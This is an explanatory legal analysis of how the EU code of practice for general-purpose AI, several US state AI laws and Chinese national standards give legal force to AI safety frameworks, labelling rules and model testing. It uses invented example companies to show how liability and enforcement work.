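Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must use other means to show that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. In a July 2025 post on X, it called the copyright provisions an overreach and said other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation.

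Meta refused to sign the code, PYMNTS reported, and was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list either. The Act still applies to any of these companies that places a general-purpose model on the EU market.

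### How the code affects a fine

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, the same limits that apply to large providers of high-risk systems. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act or for obstructing its supervision, for instance by giving misleading answers to a formal request or refusing access to a model. Departing from a code of practice is not a ground for a fine.

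The code can still affect the size of a fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to take into account "commitments made in relevant codes of practice" when it sets one, and *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* cites this phrase as evidence of how closely the Act ties codes to enforcement. The Commission says in its guidelines that it may treat commitments a provider has implemented as a mitigating factor.

The Act's wording is broader than the guidelines'. It covers commitments a company made, whether or not it kept them, and does not specify that they must reduce the fine. If Cedar promised to test its models for a danger and never did, the Commission could perhaps argue that the broken promise showed negligence. It could not use this argument against Elm, which made no such promise. Signing therefore carries some legal risk for a company that does not intend to keep its commitments, although no court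 has yet ruled on the point.

### Could the Commission make the code compulsory?

Until July 2026, Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it "a general validity within the Union" through an implementing act, a binding measure that sets out how to apply a law. The AI Act did not define "general validity". It might have meant that the code applied to companies that had not signed it, or only that every member state had to accept the code as adequate.

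The Commission seems never to have used this power, and it no longer has it. When the European Union amended the Act in July 2026, it replaced all of Article 56(6). The new text only requires the Commission to assess and monitor codes and publish its assessment. The Commission's 2025 guidelines still describe the old power, so a reader who relies on them could think that the code might still become law this way.

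Under Article 56(9), reprinted on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56* page, the Commission may also adopt common rules through an implementing act if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. According to the guidelines, such rules would apply to all providers. But the code was ready in time and the Commission found it adequate, so the Commission would have to reverse that assessment before it could copy much of the code into common rules. Soon after the code was published, the law firm Mishcon de Reya noted in *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) that the code's structure suggested it could inspire a binding framework.

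### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. For that year, it promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet implemented every commitment. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require changes or a recall, and impose fines. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

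The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool and separate channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on someone else's model. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model.

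In Mätzler's reading, the AI Office now expects a provider to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Strictly, Elm has to comply with the Act, not the code's chapters, but the phrase may well describe how the requests look to the people who answer them.

The AI Office may be limited in how much it can check. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism in October of the pace and resources of enforcement. A small team has good reason to prefer signatories, whose measures follow a common structure, to companies that each explain their compliance differently.

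### Commitment 8, step by step

Article 55 requires a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not specify who in the company should do it. Commitment 8 of the code addresses this. Under Measure 8.1, as quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), signatories "will clearly define responsibilities for managing the systemic risks" of their models at all levels of the organisation. Measure 8.2 covers the staff, money, information and computing power that those responsible need, and Measure 8.3 calls for a healthy risk culture.

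The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, explains what this commitment means. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which the Commission considers most in need of clarification. The measure covers four responsibilities: overseeing how the company manages risk, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and providing assurance that the arrangements work.

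The report interprets these as lawyers interpret legislation, by examining the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose of the measure. It also considers two general principles of EU law, proportionality (a burden should not exceed what its aim requires) and *effet utile* (a provision should be read so that it has a practical effect). The report compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the results into recommendations, including a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

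Suppose Cedar wants its head of research to own the risks of a new model and also monitor how well the company manages them. (The example is invented but follows the report's methods.) The ordinary meaning of the words doesn't settle whether this is allowed, since one person can hold two responsibilities, but the surrounding text helps more. Under Measure 8.1, a signatory is presumed to fulfil the measure if, among other things, the executive in charge of support and monitoring does not also run research or product development. Giving the two responsibilities to different people is therefore safer, though it may not be the only acceptable arrangement.

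The purpose of the measure supports the same conclusion, because monitoring achieves little if people check their own work. Proportionality might allow a company of 40 people to combine the roles and add some outside review, but Cedar, with thousands of employees, would struggle to justify combining them.

Measure 1.1 then requires Cedar to describe its choice in its safety framework, the document in which it explains how it manages systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page tells signatories to submit their frameworks to the AI Office through a secure platform. A broad duty in Article 55 thus becomes a job description that an official can compare with what the company does.

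If the framework assigns oversight to a board committee that has never met, Cedar is not adhering to the code and can no longer cite Commitment 8 as evidence of compliance. To fine Cedar, the Commission would still have to prove a breach of the Act, such as a failure to assess the model's risks properly or a misleading answer about the committee when formally asked. Some US state laws, by contrast, penalise a developer for departing from its own published framework.

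Companies have begun to describe their existing work in the code's terms. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI outlined how its safety, security and transparency work aligned with the code.

### Does the code add duties to the Act?

The Commission says the code "does not impose obligations" and only helps providers meet those they already have. This fits the structure of the Act. Articles 53 and 55 apply to Cedar and Elm alike, only a breach of the Act can lead to a fine, and both companies may choose a different method of complying.

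Others besides Meta think the code goes further than the Act. Lawyers at William Fry considered its copyright section stricter, according to a summary of their analysis in Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*. The law firm Paul, Weiss advised providers to weigh the code's "enhanced commitments" against the benefits of signing. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but does not say that outsiders must do it, whereas the code's safety chapter calls for independent external evaluators in many cases. The Commission acknowledged in its guidelines that such evaluators still have little experience and may use inconsistent methods.

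The Commission has the better argument about legal duty, but its further claim that the code adds no burden is harder to accept. Developers could comply with Article 55 in several ways, and the code specifies one in detail. A signatory that had managed its risks well without a separate assurance function would have to create one or find another way to fulfil Measure 8.1. Only the Court of Justice can finally decide whether Article 55 already required this.

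Elm can leave out the assurance function and explain, for example, that an outside auditor does the same work. If the Commission rejects that explanation and wants to fine Elm, it cannot simply cite Commitment 8 and will have to show what Article 55 required and how Elm fell short.

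## What legal weight do US state AI laws give to NIST and ISO frameworks?

US state AI laws give the NIST framework and ISO standards little legal weight. Colorado's law relied on them most, but the state repealed it before it could take effect. In Texas, following a NIST document helps a company with one narrow defence. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish how they approach such standards, but not to follow them. However, those three states require a developer to comply with its own published safety framework, a requirement that goes further than the EU code of practice.

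### What Colorado repealed

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in important decisions such as hiring. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a company that used AI for such decisions could have shown reasonable care by maintaining a risk management programme consistent with the NIST framework.

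That programme was also compulsory for those companies, as Fryc explains in *Incentives or Obligations?*, a survey for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. They could base it on the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework. The companies and the systems' developers could use compliance with such a framework as a defence if the state's attorney general sued them.

The 2024 Act was due to start on 30 June 2026 but never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by xAI delays it.

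Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, does not mention NIST or ISO. It has no presumption of reasonable care and no defence for following a framework. As Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes, it also drops the duty of reasonable care, so developers have less need for such a defence. They must instead tell their business customers what a system is for, what kinds of data they trained it on and its known limitations. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

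Suppose rejected applicants in Colorado accuse Alder, the invented provider of a hiring tool, of sex discrimination. They would rely on the state's existing discrimination law, and the court would divide any fault between Alder and the employer. Alder could still offer its NIST-based programme as evidence that it had been careful, but no AI statute sets the weight of that evidence. Complying with the new Act would not be a defence to the discrimination claim.

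### The narrow defence in Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, it covers anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in Texas, does business there, or makes a product or service that Texans use.

Most of the prohibitions for companies in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) depend on intent. The chapter bars anyone from developing or deploying an AI system in a way intended to encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. It also bars developing or deploying any AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and an unequal effect on different groups is not enough by itself to prove that intent.

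The defence is in section 552.105(e). A court may not find a defendant liable if the defendant discovers a violation in one of these ways:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred;
- testing, including adversarial testing;
- following guidelines set by state agencies;
- an internal review process, if the defendant also "substantially complies" with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised risk management framework for AI.

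The profile is a separate document in which NIST applies its general framework to generative AI and suggests specific actions. The general framework would presumably count as "another" recognised framework, and so might ISO/IEC 42001, although the law doesn't name either.

Lawyers summarise this provision differently. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* treats substantial compliance with a framework as a defence in its own right. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats it as a condition of the defence for companies that discover a violation through their own risk review. The statute supports the second reading. Under the first, the words "an internal review process" would have no effect, because a company that substantially complied with a framework would have a defence whether or not it had reviewed anything.

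A company that finds a violation through testing therefore needs no framework. Texas also presumes that every defendant used reasonable care, whether or not it followed NIST's framework. The attorney general can rebut that presumption, but following a framework does not strengthen it.

The phrase "most recent version" makes this a dynamic reference, so NIST can change the conditions of a Texas defence without a vote by the Texas legislature. Whether a legislature may hand over such power is a constitutional question. If NIST renamed the profile, a company that could not show that the renamed profile was the same document could still rely on another recognised framework.

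Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, and must first give the company 60 days' notice. If the company fixes the violation in that time, documents how, and changes its internal policies to prevent another, the attorney general cannot sue. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for each incurable one. For a continuing violation, the penalty is $2,000 to $40,000 a day. State agencies can also sanction companies they license, once a court has found a violation and the attorney general has recommended sanctions.

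### How California binds a developer to its own text

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which covers the most powerful AI models, places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The law limits catastrophic risk to certain dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. One is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into the framework.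 Others include the thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities and the security of unreleased models.

The law requires a developer to "comply with" its own framework, but the framework only has to say how the developer "approaches" the standards. A developer could write: "We reviewed the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. We use NIST's advice on assigning responsibility, but our own method for measuring dangerous capabilities, because neither text provides one." That seems to satisfy the clause on standards. Omitting such a statement would not, and the state can penalise a developer for failing to publish a compliant document.

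The Governor of California (2025) summarised the duty in stronger terms than the statute, saying that a company must describe how it "has incorporated" the standards. This wording implies that every company has incorporated some. The statute does not state this, and it names no standard that a company must adopt.

Once the company publishes the framework, it must keep the commitments it chose to make there. If it promises that outside experts will test whether every new model could help with biological weapons, and it releases one without that test, it has broken the law even if the model turns out to be harmless. Only the attorney general can sue, and may seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. A materially false or misleading statement by the company about its compliance with the framework is a separate violation, unless the company made the statement in good faith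 and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

In California, a developer violates the law by breaking its promise. The same promise has less force under the EU code of practice, because the Commission would still have to prove a breach of the AI Act. But California lets the developer write the promise and change it later. The developer must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but the law does not require the attorney general to approve the change or the justification to be a good one.

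This arrangement rewards vague drafting, because "We test models as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to run a named test before each release. The law discourages vagueness a little, since the framework must cover all ten subjects and the public can compare it with competitors' frameworks, but the state sets no minimum level of safety.

The clause names no document or edition, so it is neither a static nor a dynamic reference to any particular standard. A developer can create such a reference in its own framework. For example, by promising to follow "the latest version" of the NIST framework, it binds itself to future revisions, at least until it amends the promise.

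For incident reporting, a federal text can become binding more directly. Developers must report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting requirements. A developer can then choose to follow the designated text, and California will treat the developer as complying with the state's reporting rules to the extent that it meets that text's requirements. Departing from the text then violates state law, so federal guidance that is not otherwise binding could bind a developer, but only if the developer opted in.

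### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's law. According to the text on the New York State Senate website, the act requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that describes "in detail" how it "handles" incorporating standards and best practices. The corresponding sentence in California's law does not require detail, so a two-line statement that might be enough there could fall short in New York. The cited standards are optional in both states.

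A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will implement the RAISE Act, and enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The attorney general can sue, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies California's clause on standards almost word for word, but the duty to publish a framework and comply with it does not start until 1 January 2028. From that date, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit requirement as the first in any state.

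The auditor must have experience with technical experts in the safety of frontier models and no financial interest in the developer. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents and cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor then reports whether the developer substantially complied with the section on frameworks, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

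This makes broken promises easier to discover, but the auditor still judges the company largely against its own framework. If the company states in its framework that it considered and rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the auditor has no grounds to report a deviation from that standard.

The Illinois law contains one compulsory reference to outside standards. Auditors "shall" work in a way "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The law does not name or date those standards, so it seems to refer to whatever the profession currently accepts. Auditors of AI safety frameworks have much less guidance of this kind than financial auditors, whose rules are well established. The first audits may help establish what "generally accepted" means.

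Illinois also lets developers follow a designated federal text instead of state requirements and, unlike California, allows that text to replace the whole Act. The federal text must require independent audits equivalent to or stricter than the Act's, and none seems to meet that condition yet.

The laws compare as follows in late 2026.

| State | How the law cites standards | Edition | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
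|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado (from January 2027) | Not at all | None | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation |
| Texas | Condition of one route to a statutory defence | Most recent version (dynamic) | Attorney general; licensing agencies may add sanctions | $200,000 per violation that cannot be cured, or $40,000 a day for a continuing one |
| California | Duty to publish an approach to standards | No document or edition named | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
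| New York (from January 2027) | Duty to publish in detail how it handles standards | No document or edition named | Attorney general, with a new state office implementing the law | $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois (framework and audits from 2028) | Duty to publish an approach to standards | No document or edition named | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

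Montana has a similar but narrower law. Fryc reports that it requires companies that deploy AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that considers external standards. Because companies only have to consider those standards, they are also free to choose something else.

### When a developer skips a suggested action

Suppose Cedar, the invented developer of general-purpose models, is large enough to be covered by California's law and says publicly that it follows the NIST framework. NIST's Generative AI Profile suggests adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. Cedar skips this testing for a new model. A user then gets expert help from the model in making a chemical weapon, and an attack with the weapon seriously injures 60 people.

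Cedar is probably not liable under the Texas Act, whether or not it followed the NIST profile. It was careless, but it did not intentionally aim to encourage a crime, and Texas does not hold a developer liable when another person uses its system in a way the Act prohibits.

The profile would matter only in rather unusual circumstances. Suppose instead that a product team at Cedar deliberately designed a chatbot to encourage illegal gambling, and an internal review discovered this. Cedar would have to show that it substantially complied with the current profile or another recognised framework. One skipped action would probably not defeat that claim, since "substantially" allows for some gaps, but a court might be less forgiving if the skipped action was a test that would have exposed the chatbot. If a customer's complaint had alerted Cedar first, Cedar would not need to mention NIST.

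Under California law, the result in the chemical weapon case depends on what Cedar wrote in its published framework. If Cedar wrote "we carry out every action suggested in the profile before release", it has failed to comply with its own framework and faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general could seek the penalty even if nobody was hurt.

If the framework instead says "we use the profile as a guide and record our reasons for omitting any action", Cedar is in breach on this point only if it failed to record its reasons. The most natural wording, "we follow the NIST framework", is also the most difficult. The attorney general would argue that an ordinary reader expects Cedar to do what NIST suggests. Cedar would reply that NIST designed its suggestions for companies to choose from, so it followed the framework by choosing. Cedar's reply is quite strong, unless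 its records show that the team forgot an action rather than choosing to omit it.

If Cedar made the claim only on a marketing page, it has not broken its framework. The attorney general could still allege that Cedar made a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Cedar might answer that the claim was reasonable and made in good faith.

The injured people cannot sue under either state's AI law. They could sue Cedar for negligence, and the California law expressly leaves other legal duties in place.

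### Can anyone comply with voluntary guidance?

The NIST framework sets no threshold for compliance, and NIST issues no certificates, so a company has no fixed test to meet. If "complies" meant carrying out every suggested action, a company would have to ignore NIST's own advice to select those that suit its systems, but if it only meant adopting the framework's vocabulary, any company with a policy document would qualify.

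A court in Texas would probably look for something in between. A company could review each action in the profile, note which ones apply to its product, and keep dated evidence of what it did and why it left out the rest. The statutory defence would work much like a duty to consider, except that the company would also have to show it had carried out the actions it chose. When investigating a complaint, the attorney general can already request the system's performance metrics, its known limitations and a description of how the company monitors it. Those records would make it harder for a company to claim a programme that didn't exist.

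The Texas law is also unclear about timing. It requires compliance with the "most recent version" but does not specify whether that means the latest version when the company built the system, when it found the violation or when the case reached court. If NIST published a revision in between, a company that followed the right edition at the time might still have to defend its choice.

Compliance may be easier to prove for a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001, since an outside auditor has already checked its management system against definite requirements. The company would still have to persuade the court that a management system standard counts as a "risk management framework". Texas has not said who decides which frameworks qualify. A New York bill, S 1169, would let the attorney general name them, but Fryc found that most of the other bills leave the question open.

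California partly avoids this problem because the attorney general compares the company's conduct with what the company itself has written. The problem remains wherever the company has written only that it follows NIST.

### The case for these defences

Fryc makes a practical case for following these frameworks. A company can't build a separate programme for every AI law in fifty states, but it can run one programme based on a recognised framework and show it to any regulator. A documented programme also gives regulators a reason to trust the company when something goes wrong.

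Vague guidance also works better as the basis for a defence than as a mandate. A company that misjudges which of NIST's suggestions it needs to follow could face a penalty under a mandate. Under a defence, it would at worst lose the defence, and it could still try to avoid liability another way.

Texas's version also makes internal testing safer by protecting companies that discover their own violations. Without that protection, a company's lawyers may prefer that nobody looks for violations, because looking creates evidence against the company. However, the defence does not expressly require the company to have found the violation before the attorney general did, or to have fixed it. A court may well read in some such condition, because otherwise a company could wait until it was accused before searching for a violation.

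The Texas defence gives companies little incentive to adopt NIST's work. The Act mostly punishes deliberate wrongdoing, so companies that manage risk carefully rarely need the defence, and there are easier ways to avoid liability. Colorado's 2024 Act would have been a better test because an honest company could breach its duty of care by accident. That Act was repealed, so there is no record of whether companies would have changed their behaviour to gain its defence.

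Legislators in several states have proposed legal protections for companies that follow AI standards or industry best practices. According to Fryc, Washington State's HB 2157 would presume that a company following the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 meets the bill's requirements. The EU has a similar presumption of conformity, but it applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard against the law. Bills in Maryland, Vermont and Illinois would protect companies from product liability claims if they followed industry best practices.

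Fryc concludes that NIST and ISO frameworks are becoming "de facto legal requirements". The statutes alone do not support that conclusion, particularly since Colorado's repeal, which came after Fryc's survey. Fryc's better evidence is that courts use industry standards to judge negligence, whether or not there is an AI statute.

### Federal pre-emption

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, but no federal statute appears to have displaced these five laws as of late 2026. President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The compliance news service GRIP reports that the order also creates a task force to bring lawsuits. The order does not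 itself cancel any state law; that would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

The White House later published a policy framework calling for pre-emption of state laws that regulate AI development. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) considers the California and New York laws likely targets of a federal challenge. Illinois still enacted its own law in July. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three states have together created what is essentially a national framework without federal action.

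The states have planned for federal pre-emption to different degrees. California's law does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and if a court strikes down one provision, the others survive. When Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Act, Congress was debating whether to withhold broadband money from states that regulated AI. Industry Insider quotes Abbott as instructing state agencies to protect Texas's federal funding if federal law prohibited state enforcement.

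If Congress pre-empted California's duty to publish a framework and comply with it, the state could no longer penalize Cedar under that duty for breaking its promise about adversarial testing. The promise would still be on Cedar's website, and customers or investors who had relied on it might have claims under other laws, if Congress left those laws in place.

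## How does China make AI standards compulsory?

China makes a technical standard compulsory by issuing it as a mandatory national standard, which companies must follow whether or not any other law cites it. For generative AI, the main mandatory standard covers the labelling of AI-generated content. China's safety tests for generative AI are in a recommended standard. Companies may legally ignore a recommended standard, but a company would probably struggle to launch a public chatbot in China without passing those tests.

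### Mandatory and recommended standards

Under the National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), mandatory standards "must be implemented", while the state only "encourages adoption" of recommended ones. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* explains how the designation on the cover distinguishes them: "GB", which abbreviates the Chinese for "national standard", marks a mandatory text, and "GB/T" marks a recommended one. "GB/Z" marks guidance documents, such as the eight on connecting AI agents covered in 马's (2026) report for a Chinese science newspaper, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*.

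Under Article 25, nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that does not comply with a mandatory standard. The article in effect cites every mandatory standard, including those not yet written. Ministries organise the drafting of these standards, and the State Council, China's cabinet, approves the text or authorises another body to do so. Mandatory standards are permitted only for health, safety, national security, environmental protection and "the basic needs of economic and social management", a phrase that could cover a great deal.

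The Standardization Law leaves fines for ignoring a mandatory standard to other statutes, such as those on product quality and consumer protection. It also requires the breach to go on the company's credit record. The company may also be liable in civil law.

A recommended standard can also bind a company if another law requires compliance or if the company announces that it follows the standard. Article 27 requires companies to publish the numbers and titles of the standards they implement, and their products and services must then meet the technical requirements of those standards. A company that doesn't meet them faces civil liability. California similarly holds large AI developers to the frameworks they publish, but the state's attorney general enforces them.

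A vice minister told reporters that China had nearly 200 key AI standards by August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). Mandatory ones seem rare. Digital Policy Alert's *First Batch of National Cybersecurity Standards for 2026* reports that the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) listed 48 proposed projects in January 2026 and classed them as recommended standards or guidance.

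### Labelling AI-generated content

The labelling rules consist of a set of measures and a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, released both on 14 March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025).

The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) require services to put a visible or audible label on output that could mislead the public. Providers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored inside the file. Providers may supply a copy without the visible label if a user asks for one, but they must first explain the user's labelling duties in the service agreement, and they must keep logs for at least six months. Article 9 waives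 only the visible label, so the hidden label is presumably still required.

Social media platforms must also check uploads for the metadata and add their own notice, and app stores must check the labelling materials of any app that offers generative AI. People who post AI-generated content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

The measures require "conspicuous notification labels in appropriate places", which is open to much interpretation, but the standard is more specific. Suppose Cedar, the invented developer of general-purpose models, offers a video generator to the public in China, and it produces a clip of 1920 by 1080 pixels. According to Geopolitechs' translation of GB 45438-2025, the opening frame must carry text at an edge or corner that combines "AI" or "artificial intelligence" with a word for "generated" or "synthesised". The characters must be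 at least 5 percent as high as the shortest side of the frame (54 pixels here) and stay on screen for at least two seconds. An audio clip needs a spoken notice or a short-long-short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI". For written text, a superscript "AI" is enough.

The standard also prescribes the metadata, including its field names. Cedar must add a field called "AIGC" containing Cedar's name or code, a unique number for the clip and the value 1, meaning the content is AI-generated. A platform that finds no metadata would presumably enter 2 ("may be" AI-generated) if the user declares the clip as AI-made, or 3 ("suspected") if the user declares nothing but the platform detects traces of AI. Digital watermarks are optional.

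An inspector could check most of these requirements with a ruler and a stopwatch, but would have to judge whether a font is "clear and distinguishable". In August 2025, TC260 adopted six practice guides that give finer technical detail, including one on metadata in text files, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Text Content*.

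GB 45438-2025 binds Cedar twice, because Article 11 of the measures separately requires service providers to meet "the requirements of mandatory national standards" when they label content. That clause is a dynamic reference, so it will also cover a revised edition or a second mandatory standard on labelling.

### Enforcement so far

The measures leave penalties to other laws. Regulators began using those laws within three months. In November 2025 they summoned the operators of a batch of apps, set deadlines for corrections, and removed apps from stores or shut them down, according to MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025). The CAC published more cases in February 2026.

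On 28 April 2026 the regulator announced action against the video editor CapCut and two other apps, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) lists regulatory interviews, orders to correct the problem and formal warnings, but no fines. China Daily (2026) reported that the regulator also penalised the individuals responsible. Users have also lost social media accounts, over 98,000 of them according to a machine-written summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026).

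These penalties look milder than the EU's percentage fines, but removal from app stores could cost a company more than a fine. The cases are good evidence that Chinese regulators enforce the duty to label, but weaker evidence that anyone enforces the details of the standard. TechNode's report cites breaches of the Cybersecurity Law, the rules on generative AI and the labelling measures, but does not specify whether the apps had no labels or labels in the wrong form.

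### Tests in a recommended standard

TC260 first published its security requirements for generative AI in February 2024, as a technical document numbered TC260-003. They became the basis for a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The translated standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), lists Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud among its drafters, so some of China's largest AI developers helped write the tests for their own products.

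Unlike the EU's draft on risk management, which lets each provider choose its own limits, GB/T 45654-2025 gives numbers.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random sample before and after collection | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data after filtering | 4,000 items of each type, checked by hand | At least 96% acceptable |
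| The model's answers | 1,000 questions checked by hand, and 1,000 by software | At least 90% safe |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

A "safe" answer contains none of 31 listed risks, which include incitement to subvert state power, age discrimination and intellectual property infringement. A model can pass with up to 100 unsafe answers in a sample of 1,000. A model that gives safe answers 89 percent of the time would therefore have about a one in six chance of passing any one test of that size.

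The second test on refusals discourages developers from making a chatbot decline anything political, which would be an easy way to pass the first. It uses questions the chatbot should answer. These must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and the chatbot may refuse only 15 out of 300.

The numbers are less strict than they appear, because whoever builds the question bank decides how hard the questions are. The standard sets a minimum size for each bank, such as 2,000 questions for the test of safe answers, and a minimum number of questions for each risk. It also calls for monthly updates, but it does not supply the questions. Two models could both score 92 percent even if one faced skilled attempts to trick it and the other faced blunt requests that any model would refuse.

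Even a company that adopts the standard does not have to treat every figure in it alike. The limits of 5 percent for data sources and 90 percent for answers are in the main text. The pass marks for refusals appear only in an appendix marked "for reference". On refusals, the main text requires the model to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others.

### How filing gives the tests practical force

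China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people. Most general chatbots fall into this category. In practice, a company needs to complete the filing before launching a service, and the authorities can delay one they consider unsafe.

GB/T 45654-2025 covers the same services. According to its introduction, it supports "filing and registration management, testing, and evaluation". Under its scope clause, oversight departments and outside evaluators can also use it as a reference. Officials who decide on filings can therefore consult this set of tests, and the state has issued no equally detailed alternative.

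Suppose Cedar wants to launch a chatbot in China, but only 86 percent of the chatbot's answers pass the standard's safety test. Cedar has not broken the Standardization Law, because the standard is only recommended, but it still has to convince officials that the chatbot is safe. It could argue that its own test is better, and the standard's recommended status doesn't prevent officials from agreeing. But they have no obvious reason to take the risk, and competitors can sell a similar product while Cedar argues. Most companies would retrain the model and run the test again.

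This puts more pressure on Cedar than a harmonised standard puts on a provider of hiring tools in the EU, because that provider can go to market on its own assessment. In China, any dispute over methods arises before the company can launch.

It is harder to judge how strictly officials apply the tests. The standard does not bar a company that fails a test from filing. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China. Any developer of a large model would find it very hard to prove that it had met some requirements, such as obtaining consent from everyone whose personal information appears in the training data.

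Filing gives regulators another chance to check labels. Under Article 12 of the labelling measures, companies must include material on labelling when they file algorithms or go through a safety assessment.

### New mandatory standards in 2026

The mandatory AI standards that China issued in 2026 concern vehicles. One, on combined driver assistance, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that another, GB 44721-2026, applies from 1 July 2027 and covers cars and goods vehicles that drive themselves under some or most conditions.

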